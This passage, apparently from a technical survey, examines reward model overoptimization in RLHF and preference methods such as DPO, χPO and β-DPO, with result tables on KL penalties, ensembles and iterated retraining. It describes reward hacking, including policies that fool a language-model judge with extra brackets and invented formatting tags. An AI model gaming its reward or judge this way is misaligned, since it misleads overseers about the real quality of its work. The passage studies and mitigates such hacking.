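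The same formula implies that k rounds move the peak from d to k times d, which multiplies the budget K* by k² and the gain at the peak by k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 321 and raise the gain from 1.8 to 7.2. Every round would add as much gain as the first, however many rounds were run. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. They also named its two doubtful assumptions, that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add up from one round to the next.

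### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the RLHF cycle four times with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. They then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (λ = 0.0001).

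In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL distances when each round restarted the policy from the original reference policy. Only the proxy had changed, so this is good evidence that an unreliable proxy caused the collapse.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the accumulated data, which helps to separate the effect of fresher comparisons from the effect of more comparisons. One version trained each reward model only on the latest 1,000 instructions. It too avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first round, so the newer responses must have made a difference. Keeping the data from every round did better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Drawing a sample of constant size from all the rounds was only slightly better than using the latest data alone.

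These gains are larger than the log(pM) rule predicts. Under that rule, four times as much data should support only log 4, or 1.4, more nats, and the version with no extra data should have gained nothing. The first comparison is rough, because a nat of KL represents less optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. The theorem rules out such gains by assuming that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. A policy trained on an earlier reward model produces the responses that this reward model overrates, and new labels on those responses correct the errors that the policy exploited.

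The improvement did not continue at the predicted rate. Most versions gained little after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged at large KL in every round, most rapidly in the first. Retraining extended the range of KL over which the proxy was reliable but did not remove the limit.

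Starting each round from the previous round's policy, the procedure the 2022 formula describes, worked worst. The policy had already overoptimized and its outputs had lost variety, and it did not recover even with better reward models. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of the weights before and after the previous round gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

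The formula describes many short rounds, but each of these rounds ran well past its peak, so this is not quite a fair test. A developer who stopped each round early might be able to continue from the latest policy, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping in that case. Still, their results show that developers cannot rely on a new reward model to undo the damage from an old one.

### Moving the reference policy

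If KL limits keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, a retrained reward model calls for a new reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues draw this conclusion explicitly. After each stage of training, they refit the reward model and measure KL from the latest policy instead of the original one. If the reason for KL limits were the computation needed to depart from a default policy, there would be no reason to do this, since retraining a reward model does not change the default policy.

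One method reuses old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. It weights each comparison by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that generated them, so that the old data approximate data from the current policy. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three stages of this method came close to the optimum.

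The language-model results are harder to interpret. The 1-billion-parameter policies summarized Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model evaluated their summaries against reference summaries.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving reference policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

These figures, which come from single runs, suggest that about two-thirds of the improvement came from moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model. This counts against the proxy-reliability rationale, because nothing had made the proxy more accurate near the new reference policy. The most likely explanation is that the original penalty was too strong. Moving the reference policy weakens the penalty, and ordinary PPO also improved when Ackermann and colleagues tuned λ, though it still did worse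 than the full method.

The reweighting itself can explain little of the rest. Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power of 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, so a comparison whose responses had become e^100 times less likely still kept about 90% of its weight. Stronger weighting did not give better results. The refitted reward model may have helped simply because its errors differed from those the policy had already learned to exploit.

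*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses repeated rounds of DPO to separate the effect of updating the reference policy from that of updating the data. Updating only the reference policy gave a lower win rate on unfamiliar prompts than updating both. A new reference policy can correct a penalty that is too strong, but it adds no information about what people prefer.

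### New exploits after retraining

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair a reward model by training it on its known mistakes. The reward model was first trained on psychologists' choices. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote the counselor's replies in mental health conversations. During policy training, the reward kept rising, while scores on a separate counseling benchmark rose and then fell. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

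A second language model had compiled a list of such habits in the counseling replies. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply with none of the habits and a reply with at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new.

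The added comparisons contained no fresh human judgments, because the old reward model and an automatic judge chose the winners. The experiment therefore shows that removing known flaws is not enough, but not what the same number of new labels from psychologists would have done.

Repairing the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model checked the highly rewarded replies for new habits and could add a penalty for one. The table compares this method with training on the original reward model alone.

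| Task and method | Highest benchmark score | Score at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the decline much smaller. Scores still slipped by the end in both tasks, because the method can penalize a behavior only after the policy has begun to exhibit it. Baldo and colleagues report progress in training steps rather than nats, so the peaks cannot be converted into KL budgets.

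## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties: does a safer proxy need less KL control?

Retraining repairs a proxy only after a policy has exploited its errors, but an ensemble can expose some errors earlier. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and check how much their scores differ. The models should agree where the comparisons determine the score well, and they often disagree on unfamiliar responses, where each has to extrapolate. If we limit KL because the proxy becomes unreliable, a proxy that lowers its scores when the models disagree should need a weaker limit.

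### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of k reward models:

mean: (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

worst case: min(r_1, …, r_k)

variance-penalized: mean − w · variance.

The weight w sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers a response's score. Suppose three reward models score three responses, with w = 0.5. Response A is good, B is bad but gets a high score from one model, and C is bad but gets a high score from all three.

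| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.6, 1.0, 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| C | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one excessive score. The other two methods, which Coste and colleagues call conservative, rank A well above B. But every method ranks C first, because all the models give it similarly high scores.

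The mean could be enough if the models were random draws from all the gold rewards compatible with the data. The average of many such models would be the calibrated proxy described earlier, and optimizing it could not lower the gold reward on average. But developers usually build every model from the same pretrained language model, so the models share errors that averaging cannot remove.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy for the average reward model. The gap in gold reward between the two policies shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of models. The limiting policy is the best one for the gold reward only if the models' errors average to zero.

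The theorem's guarantee is useful only when the KL penalty is already strong, so it doesn't show that an ensemble can replace the penalty. In the worst case, the bound on the gap contains a factor of e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest reward in absolute value. With m = 1, the factor is 7.4 at λ = 1 and nearly 5 billion at λ = 0.1.

### The λ that prevents a decline and the λ that performs best

Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, but with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. The seed determined the order of the data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. To imitate disagreement among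 human labelers, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in a second version of the data.

The experiments used best-of-n with n up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the response selected using the ensemble had the higher gold reward on about 58% of prompts. The conservative ensembles showed no overoptimization in this range, but the mean ensemble did when the labels were noisy.

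The models' disagreement helps explain the difference. During PPO training on noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses on which the models disagreed.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.01 stopped the decline in gold reward with almost no loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed λ = 0.2, twenty times the ensembles' penalty, to stop the decline, and this substantially lowered the final gold reward. When Coste and colleagues extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps at λ = 0.01, the ensembles stayed close to their best performance, which suggests that they don't need early stopping.

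The λ with the best final performance follows a different pattern.

| Method | Best λ, exact labels | Best λ, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean ensemble | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With noisy labels, the single model's gold reward peaked and then declined at λ = 0.01, but it ended higher than at λ = 0.2. A developer who only wants to avoid a decline will therefore choose a larger λ than one who wants the best final policy.

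The mean ensemble fits the proxy-reliability rationale, because its best λ rose when the proxy got worse. The single model appears not to, but noise also shrinks the gaps between scores. A reward model that exactly fits labels with 25% flipped never gives a response more than a 75% chance of winning a comparison, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points, while exact labels allow much larger leads. Unless the scores are rescaled, the same λ restrains a policy more when the labels are noisy, so an unchanged λ can mean a smaller KL budget. The difference in scale does not explain why the mean ensemble needed ten times the penalty of a single model, and these best values are weak evidence either way.

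### A lower best λ for ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide better evidence because they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each λ. They also tested whether the members of an ensemble should share their pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times on the reward data, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

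On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On a Reddit summarization task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on optimized responses. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points. The average score rose by 1.96 points under models with the same pretraining and by only 1.68 under models with different pretraining, so models that share their pretraining also share part of their overestimation.

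The next table gives the gold reward on a task where the policy wrote helpful dialogue replies. The gold reward came from a larger T5 reward model, and each ensemble averages five models with different pretraining.

| Proxy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220M | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 | – |
| Ensemble, 220M | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 | – |
| Single, 770M | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 | – |
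| Ensemble, 770M | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 | – |
| Single, 3B | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble, 3B | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.65 |

The best λ for a single model fell from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 as the model grew. The ensemble's best λ was lower at every size, at 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. The last two are the lowest values that Eisenstein and colleagues tested at those sizes, so the true optimum may be lower. Results on the summarization task were similar, although the largest models performed best at the lowest λ with or without an ensemble.

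At λ = 0.3, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, the single 3-billion-parameter model and the ensemble both reached 0.76. The ensemble helped only when the policy could move farther from the reference, as we would expect if the proxy's errors grow with that distance.

Averaging also narrows the spread of the scores, which calls for a smaller λ even if the proxy is no better. This effect is probably too small to explain the table, where the best λ fell by at least half. When one reward model chose the best of 32 replies, scores from models with different pretraining rose about 80% as much as its own. That suggests a correlation of about 0.8 between the models' scores, in which case averaging five models narrows the spread by only 8%.

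As with larger reward models, these results support the idea that a more reliable proxy needs a weaker KL penalty. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to run as a single model, yet gold reward was higher with a weaker penalty.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not eliminate overoptimization. With the smallest reward models, the gold reward still fell when λ was too low. Measured overoptimization was greater with a PaLM 2 judge, which had not been trained on the preference data, than with the T5 gold model. The T5 gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their errors.

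Eisenstein and colleagues found several patterns that every ensemble member rewarded. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data, but about half of the policy's replies after training on the ensemble. In the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain mistakes. As with response C in the earlier example, a penalty on disagreement cannot correct these errors because every model in the ensemble makes them.

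Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and other researchers have instead tried to build ensembles that need less. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used a single language model with three small output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models and used less memory and training time. But the three separate models started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment does not show that extra output layers can match the diversity of separate pretraining.

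### Penalizing only unreliable scores

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including those that the proxy scores correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the reward model is often trained on responses from a model other than the reference policy, so the reference policy may not be at the center of the region where the proxy is accurate.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to identify that region directly. They trained the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict each next token in them. During policy training, a token to which this predictor assigns almost no probability gets the lowest possible value, and other tokens get no penalty. When a response contained none of these low-probability tokens, the proxy and the gold model agreed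 on 75.9% of comparisons with the initial policy's response. When it contained at least one, they agreed on 58.1%, not far above chance.

With this method, the gold reward kept rising at KL distances where it had already fallen in runs with an ordinary KL penalty. Ensembles of four reward models also overoptimized in the same experiments. These results support the idea that policies fail where the proxy is unreliable, but they also show that KL distance is a crude measure of where that happens. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives a related penalty from a worst-case assumption about the reward model. This penalty measures how unusual a response is in the reward model's internal representation, so changes that don't affect the representation add nothing to the penalty.

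A developer can also make the proxy itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly use a reward model to select the best of several responses, then train it to score the selected responses lower relative to a reference policy's responses. A second term in the training objective trains the model to keep predicting the original human choices. Without that term, the model could lower the scores of good and bad responses alike.

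On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy and generally performed as well as or better than policies from several direct preference methods. In this case, a safer proxy needed no explicit KL control. Their theoretical guarantee requires the preference data to cover the policy's responses, so it does not extend to arbitrary distances from the reference policy.

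Another option is to keep the KL penalty but apply it only to suspicious responses. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Within each batch, it compares each image's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models, then penalizes only the roughly 10% of images that the proxy overrates most by this measure. It also resets the reference policy from time to time and gives a bonus to good images that differ from the others.

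In one experiment, the proxy checked whether the image contained the requested text. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, separately measured image quality. Every training run lasted 600 steps.

| Method | Text accuracy (proxy) | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
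| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Full method with variety bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The full method almost matched the text accuracy of unpenalized training without its loss of quality, but the ordinary KL penalty gave the highest HPSv3 score. In a second experiment, on prompts that specify several objects and how they relate, the full method lowered the starting model's HPSv3 score to 9.27, while the ordinary penalty raised it to 10.17. Selective penalties therefore gave faster progress on the proxy but protected overall quality somewhat less. The comparison does not separate the effect of choosing which images to penalize from the effect of resetting the reference policy.

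Penalizing every image lowered accuracy on a counting task. He et al. trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten, which the starting model got right 1% of the time. After training, accuracy was 28% with no penalty, 27% with λ = 0.01 on every image and 9% with λ = 0.04. The full method reached 38%.

### Steering toward accurate regions

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on sharpness. A policy is at a sharp maximum if a small change in its weights greatly lowers the proxy reward. The paper argues that such maxima often come from errors in the proxy. If the true quality of similar responses varies only gradually, a sudden jump in the proxy reward between them must be an error.

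The method therefore penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the proxy reward changes as the weights change. It estimates this penalty by recomputing the gradient at slightly altered weights. In one setup, the extra step lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it does not apply directly to text. The method also does not help if the proxy is wrong across a broad, flat region.

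In an instruction-following experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularization without a KL penalty reached a win rate of 59.2%, against 52.8% with only a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For two smaller policies, its advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points. When the whole process was repeated with three reward models of different accuracy, the advantage was larger for less accurate reward models.

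The same paper compares a reliable proxy with an unreliable one. It trained policies on school mathematics problems, with rewards from either a rule that checked the final answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged it. The judge saw the correct answer, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

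| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when the rule supplied the reward and raised it when the judge did. For the larger policy, accuracy fell by half a point with the rule and rose by more than 53 points with the judge. Because the policies and problems were the same, the reliability of the proxy can explain this difference, but a general harm from moving away from the reference policy cannot.

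The rule-based reward was also an imperfect proxy, because it gave points for correct formatting as well as correct answers. Without a penalty, the smaller policy focused on the formatting points. Gradient regularization reduced that tendency, which may be why it improved accuracy even with a rule-based reward.

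## Direct preference methods: the same hump without a reward model

In RLHF, a separate reward model scores the policy's responses. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In their basic form, they draw no new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these methods, DPO. Policies trained this way have no explicit proxy reward to exploit, but they also get better and then worse as K grows.

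### From a KL penalty to a loss on comparisons

The derivation of DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant for the prompt.

Nobody can compute the constant, because it involves a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. If s stands for log(π/π_ref), the formula becomes

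P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ(s_A − s_B)).

DPO adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made. Developers train an ordinary reward model the same way, but in DPO the score comes from the policy itself. Researchers call λ · s the implicit reward.

The coefficient λ sets how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is one point higher, so s_A − s_B must equal 1/λ. At λ = 0.5 the difference is 2, and the ratio of A's probability to B's is 7.4 times what it was under the reference policy. At λ = 0.1 the difference is 10, and the factor is about 22,000. A smaller λ therefore gives a larger K, as in RLHF, but no term in the loss measures K.

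In theory, DPO leads to the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that this equivalence depends on an implicit condition, and that when the condition fails, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is no longer the best policy under the KL penalty.

Unanimous preferences cause a related problem. If A beats B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, however large the gap already is and whatever the value of λ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how DPO can produce a policy that always gives the same answer, because DPO lacks the restraint of a separately trained reward model.

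Two other methods set a target for the gap. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error, so the loss rises again if s_A − s_B exceeds a fixed value proportional to 1/λ. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops pushing the two responses apart once the gap reaches its target. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted SLiC to human feedback.

### The hump in three losses

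*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of λ. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. Each run then made one pass through about 92,000 summary comparisons. The gold measure was how often, on 256 new posts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

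The win rate rose and then fell with K under all three losses. Runs with a small λ, and so a wide KL budget, reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, then declined as K kept growing. IPO overoptimized less than the other two and reached a lower K at the same λ. DPO and SLiC also produced this rise and fall with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a different dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

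The rationale based on computation can't explain this decline. For a given model size, every run processed the same comparisons once, so training took about the same amount of computation at every λ. The win rate also did not penalize computation. The runs still ended at very different values of K, so K did not measure computation here, and the runs with the largest K had passed the peak.

The early peak may not conflict with the finding that more comparisons support more optimization, because each new comparison in these runs also brought another training update, which moved the policy farther from the reference policy. Isolating the effect of more data would have required comparing different amounts of data at the same K.

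The study fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The fit therefore supports plotting these curves against d, but it isn't evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula. The two shapes would be hard to tell apart anyway, because a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

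Longer summaries explain only part of the exploitation. In a repeat of the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, correcting for length changed the trade-off between K and win rate, but overoptimization remained and may even have become worse.

### One network with two jobs

Larger models overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter policy reached a much higher K than the others at the same λ and began to decline almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter policy showed little or no decline.

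In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the peak moved with the size of the reward model but hardly at all with the size of the policy. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so increasing its size improves the reward, the policy's capability and the starting point together.

If the 2022 results carry over, the improvement comes mainly from the implicit reward. There is some evidence for this, since a summary's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones. A reward that depends mostly on length is a poor guide once the policy starts writing unusually long summaries. However, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had almost no relationship to the win rate.

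An experiment could separate the two effects by optimizing a larger policy against the implicit reward of a small DPO model, and a smaller policy against that of a large one. Without such a test, the size results fit the proxy-reliability rationale but are much weaker evidence for it than the 2022 curves.

### Responses the loss never sees

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the comparisons, and only on the differences between their values of s. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each won once. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal values of s, as they do under the reference policy. They also have equal values under a policy that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%, so the loss of that policy is identical at every λ, even though its KL divergence from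 the reference policy is 1.76 nats and C appears in neither comparison. The RLHF objective would include a KL penalty of 1.76λ for this policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proves that with limited data there can be infinitely many such solutions. The solution that training finds depends on how the network generalizes. In a toy problem, the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

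Something similar happens in language models, where DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Some of this is expected because the reference policy was fine-tuned on the chosen summaries, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. The win rate improved at first as their probability fell, then declined. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss doesn't control that.

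*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why λ gives less control than it seems to. Near the starting point, the loss contains a term proportional to the square of s_A − s_B. If A and B are sampled from the current policy, reducing this term changes the policy in the same direction as reducing K. If they are sampled from the reference policy, this holds only while the two policies are close. In an example with four responses, the two directions nearly matched at high λ, but they separated quickly as λ fell and could become opposed. The term therefore restrains the policy least reliably in the runs that move farthest from the reference policy.

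They also cite earlier experiments in which methods that train on fresh responses declined less at large K than methods that reuse old ones. Differences in data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the gap.

Their remedy is to weight each comparison by the product of π/π_ref for its two responses, with a cap on the weight. This reduced overoptimization, especially at low λ. The weighting may work partly as automatic early stopping. If both responses become e^5 times less likely than under π_ref, the comparison's weight falls to about 0.00005, and it has almost no effect on training.

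### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL would be too weak a penalty even if training controlled it perfectly. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty of strength λ lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. Adding a χ² penalty of the same strength reduces the limit to roughly 1 + R/λ, or 11.

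Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

The first term comes from χ² and protects against overoptimization. The second comes from KL and keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

An example from the paper shows the difference. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response, which has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. A fourth response, also worthless, has the remaining probability. There is a good chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the reward model can identify the excellent one only by chance.

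Suppose n is 1,000, λ is 0.05 and the guess is wrong. The DPO policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and the safe response falls from 50% to 4%, although the data contained no evidence against it. The average true reward drops from 0.25 to 0.02. The χPO policy gives the safe response more than 99% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.50.

Raising λ to 0.15 would fix the problem for DPO in this example, giving a reward of 0.47. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best λ for each method, DPO approaches the reward of the safe response exponentially more slowly as the data grow. The example also depends on a reward model that uses a single guess about the rare responses. A calibrated proxy would score both at 0.5 and would not favor either over the safe one.

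The same analysis gives a recommended penalty. Let ε² be the average squared error in the reward difference between two responses from the reference policy. Let C be the average of π/π_ref over the responses of some better policy that the developer hopes to match. Apart from constant factors, χPO falls short of that policy by at most

√(C · ε²) + λC + ε²/λ.

The second term is the loss from staying too close to the reference policy, and the third is the loss from overoptimization. Their sum is smallest at

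λ = ε/√C.

The best penalty is thus proportional to the proxy's error. Because ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the recommended λ, and with unlimited data λ goes to zero. The proxy-reliability rationale predicts this, but the result is not independent evidence for it, because the theorem leaves out computation and variety, so error is the only reason for a penalty.

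The formula also implies a KL budget. The χ² term keeps the largest probability ratio near 1 + R/λ, and K can't exceed the logarithm of that ratio. Ten times as much data lowers λ by a factor of 3.2, which raises this limit by about 1.15 nats when λ is small. The achievable gain in the law of Aouad and colleagues corresponds to the same 1.15 nats. However, a developer can't calculate the ideal λ from the data because C depends on an unknown policy. Setting λ in proportion to ε alone still gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

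Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

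χPO was far more forgiving of a weak penalty or a long run. But the same λ means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. At the best setting for each method, the difference was only 0.7 points, well within the noise. Laidlaw and colleagues had likewise found almost no gain from χ² once both penalties were well tuned. In practice, χ² seems to protect developers who choose λ badly, more than it raises the peak.

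The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Developers often use public datasets with responses from other models, some of them proprietary. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this assumption by training an ensemble of DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data. They give each response roughly the lowest probability that any policy in the ensemble assigns it, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The method did better than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, though the proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses.

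To sample exactly from the combined policy, the method draws responses from one member and rejects some of them. If one member gives A 60% and B 40%, and another gives A 20% and B 80%, the lower probabilities are 20% for A and 40% for B. They sum to 60%, so an accepted response takes about 1.7 draws on average, ignoring a correction for each prompt. The more the members disagree, the more draws it takes. A developer who pays for sampling would therefore spend the most on the prompts where the proxy is least reliable, so the two reasons for caution are not always separate.

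### Matching λ to the comparisons

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether the best penalty tracks the quality of the data. (Their β is the coefficient written λ here.) They trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. In the "low gap" version, both responses came from the original dataset. In the "high gap" version, they replaced the rejected response with a usually much worse one from a small Pythia model.

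The best λ differed between low-gap and high-gap pairs. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from 42% to 33% with low-gap pairs, while a higher λ generally helped with high-gap pairs. Wu and colleagues regard the low-gap pairs as higher in quality, because choosing between two similar responses gives more information, and they conclude that λ should be smaller when the data are better.

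That agrees with the tracking hypothesis only if quality means informativeness. The high-gap pairs probably have less label noise, since almost anyone can see which response is better. But the result can also follow from the DPO formula without any difference in reliability. If A wins 55% of the time, its lead is 0.2 points, which at λ = 0.1 requires a difference of 2 in s. If A wins 99% of the time, the lead is 4.6 points and the required difference is 46. One-sided comparisons push the policy much farther at the same λ, and a higher λ may just bring K back to where it would have been. Wu and colleagues report the best λ for each dataset but not the K at which the win rate peaked, so their test doesn't show that the best KL budget changed.

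Their method adjusts λ for each batch of comparisons:

λ_batch = λ_0 · [1 + c · (M_batch − M_0)].

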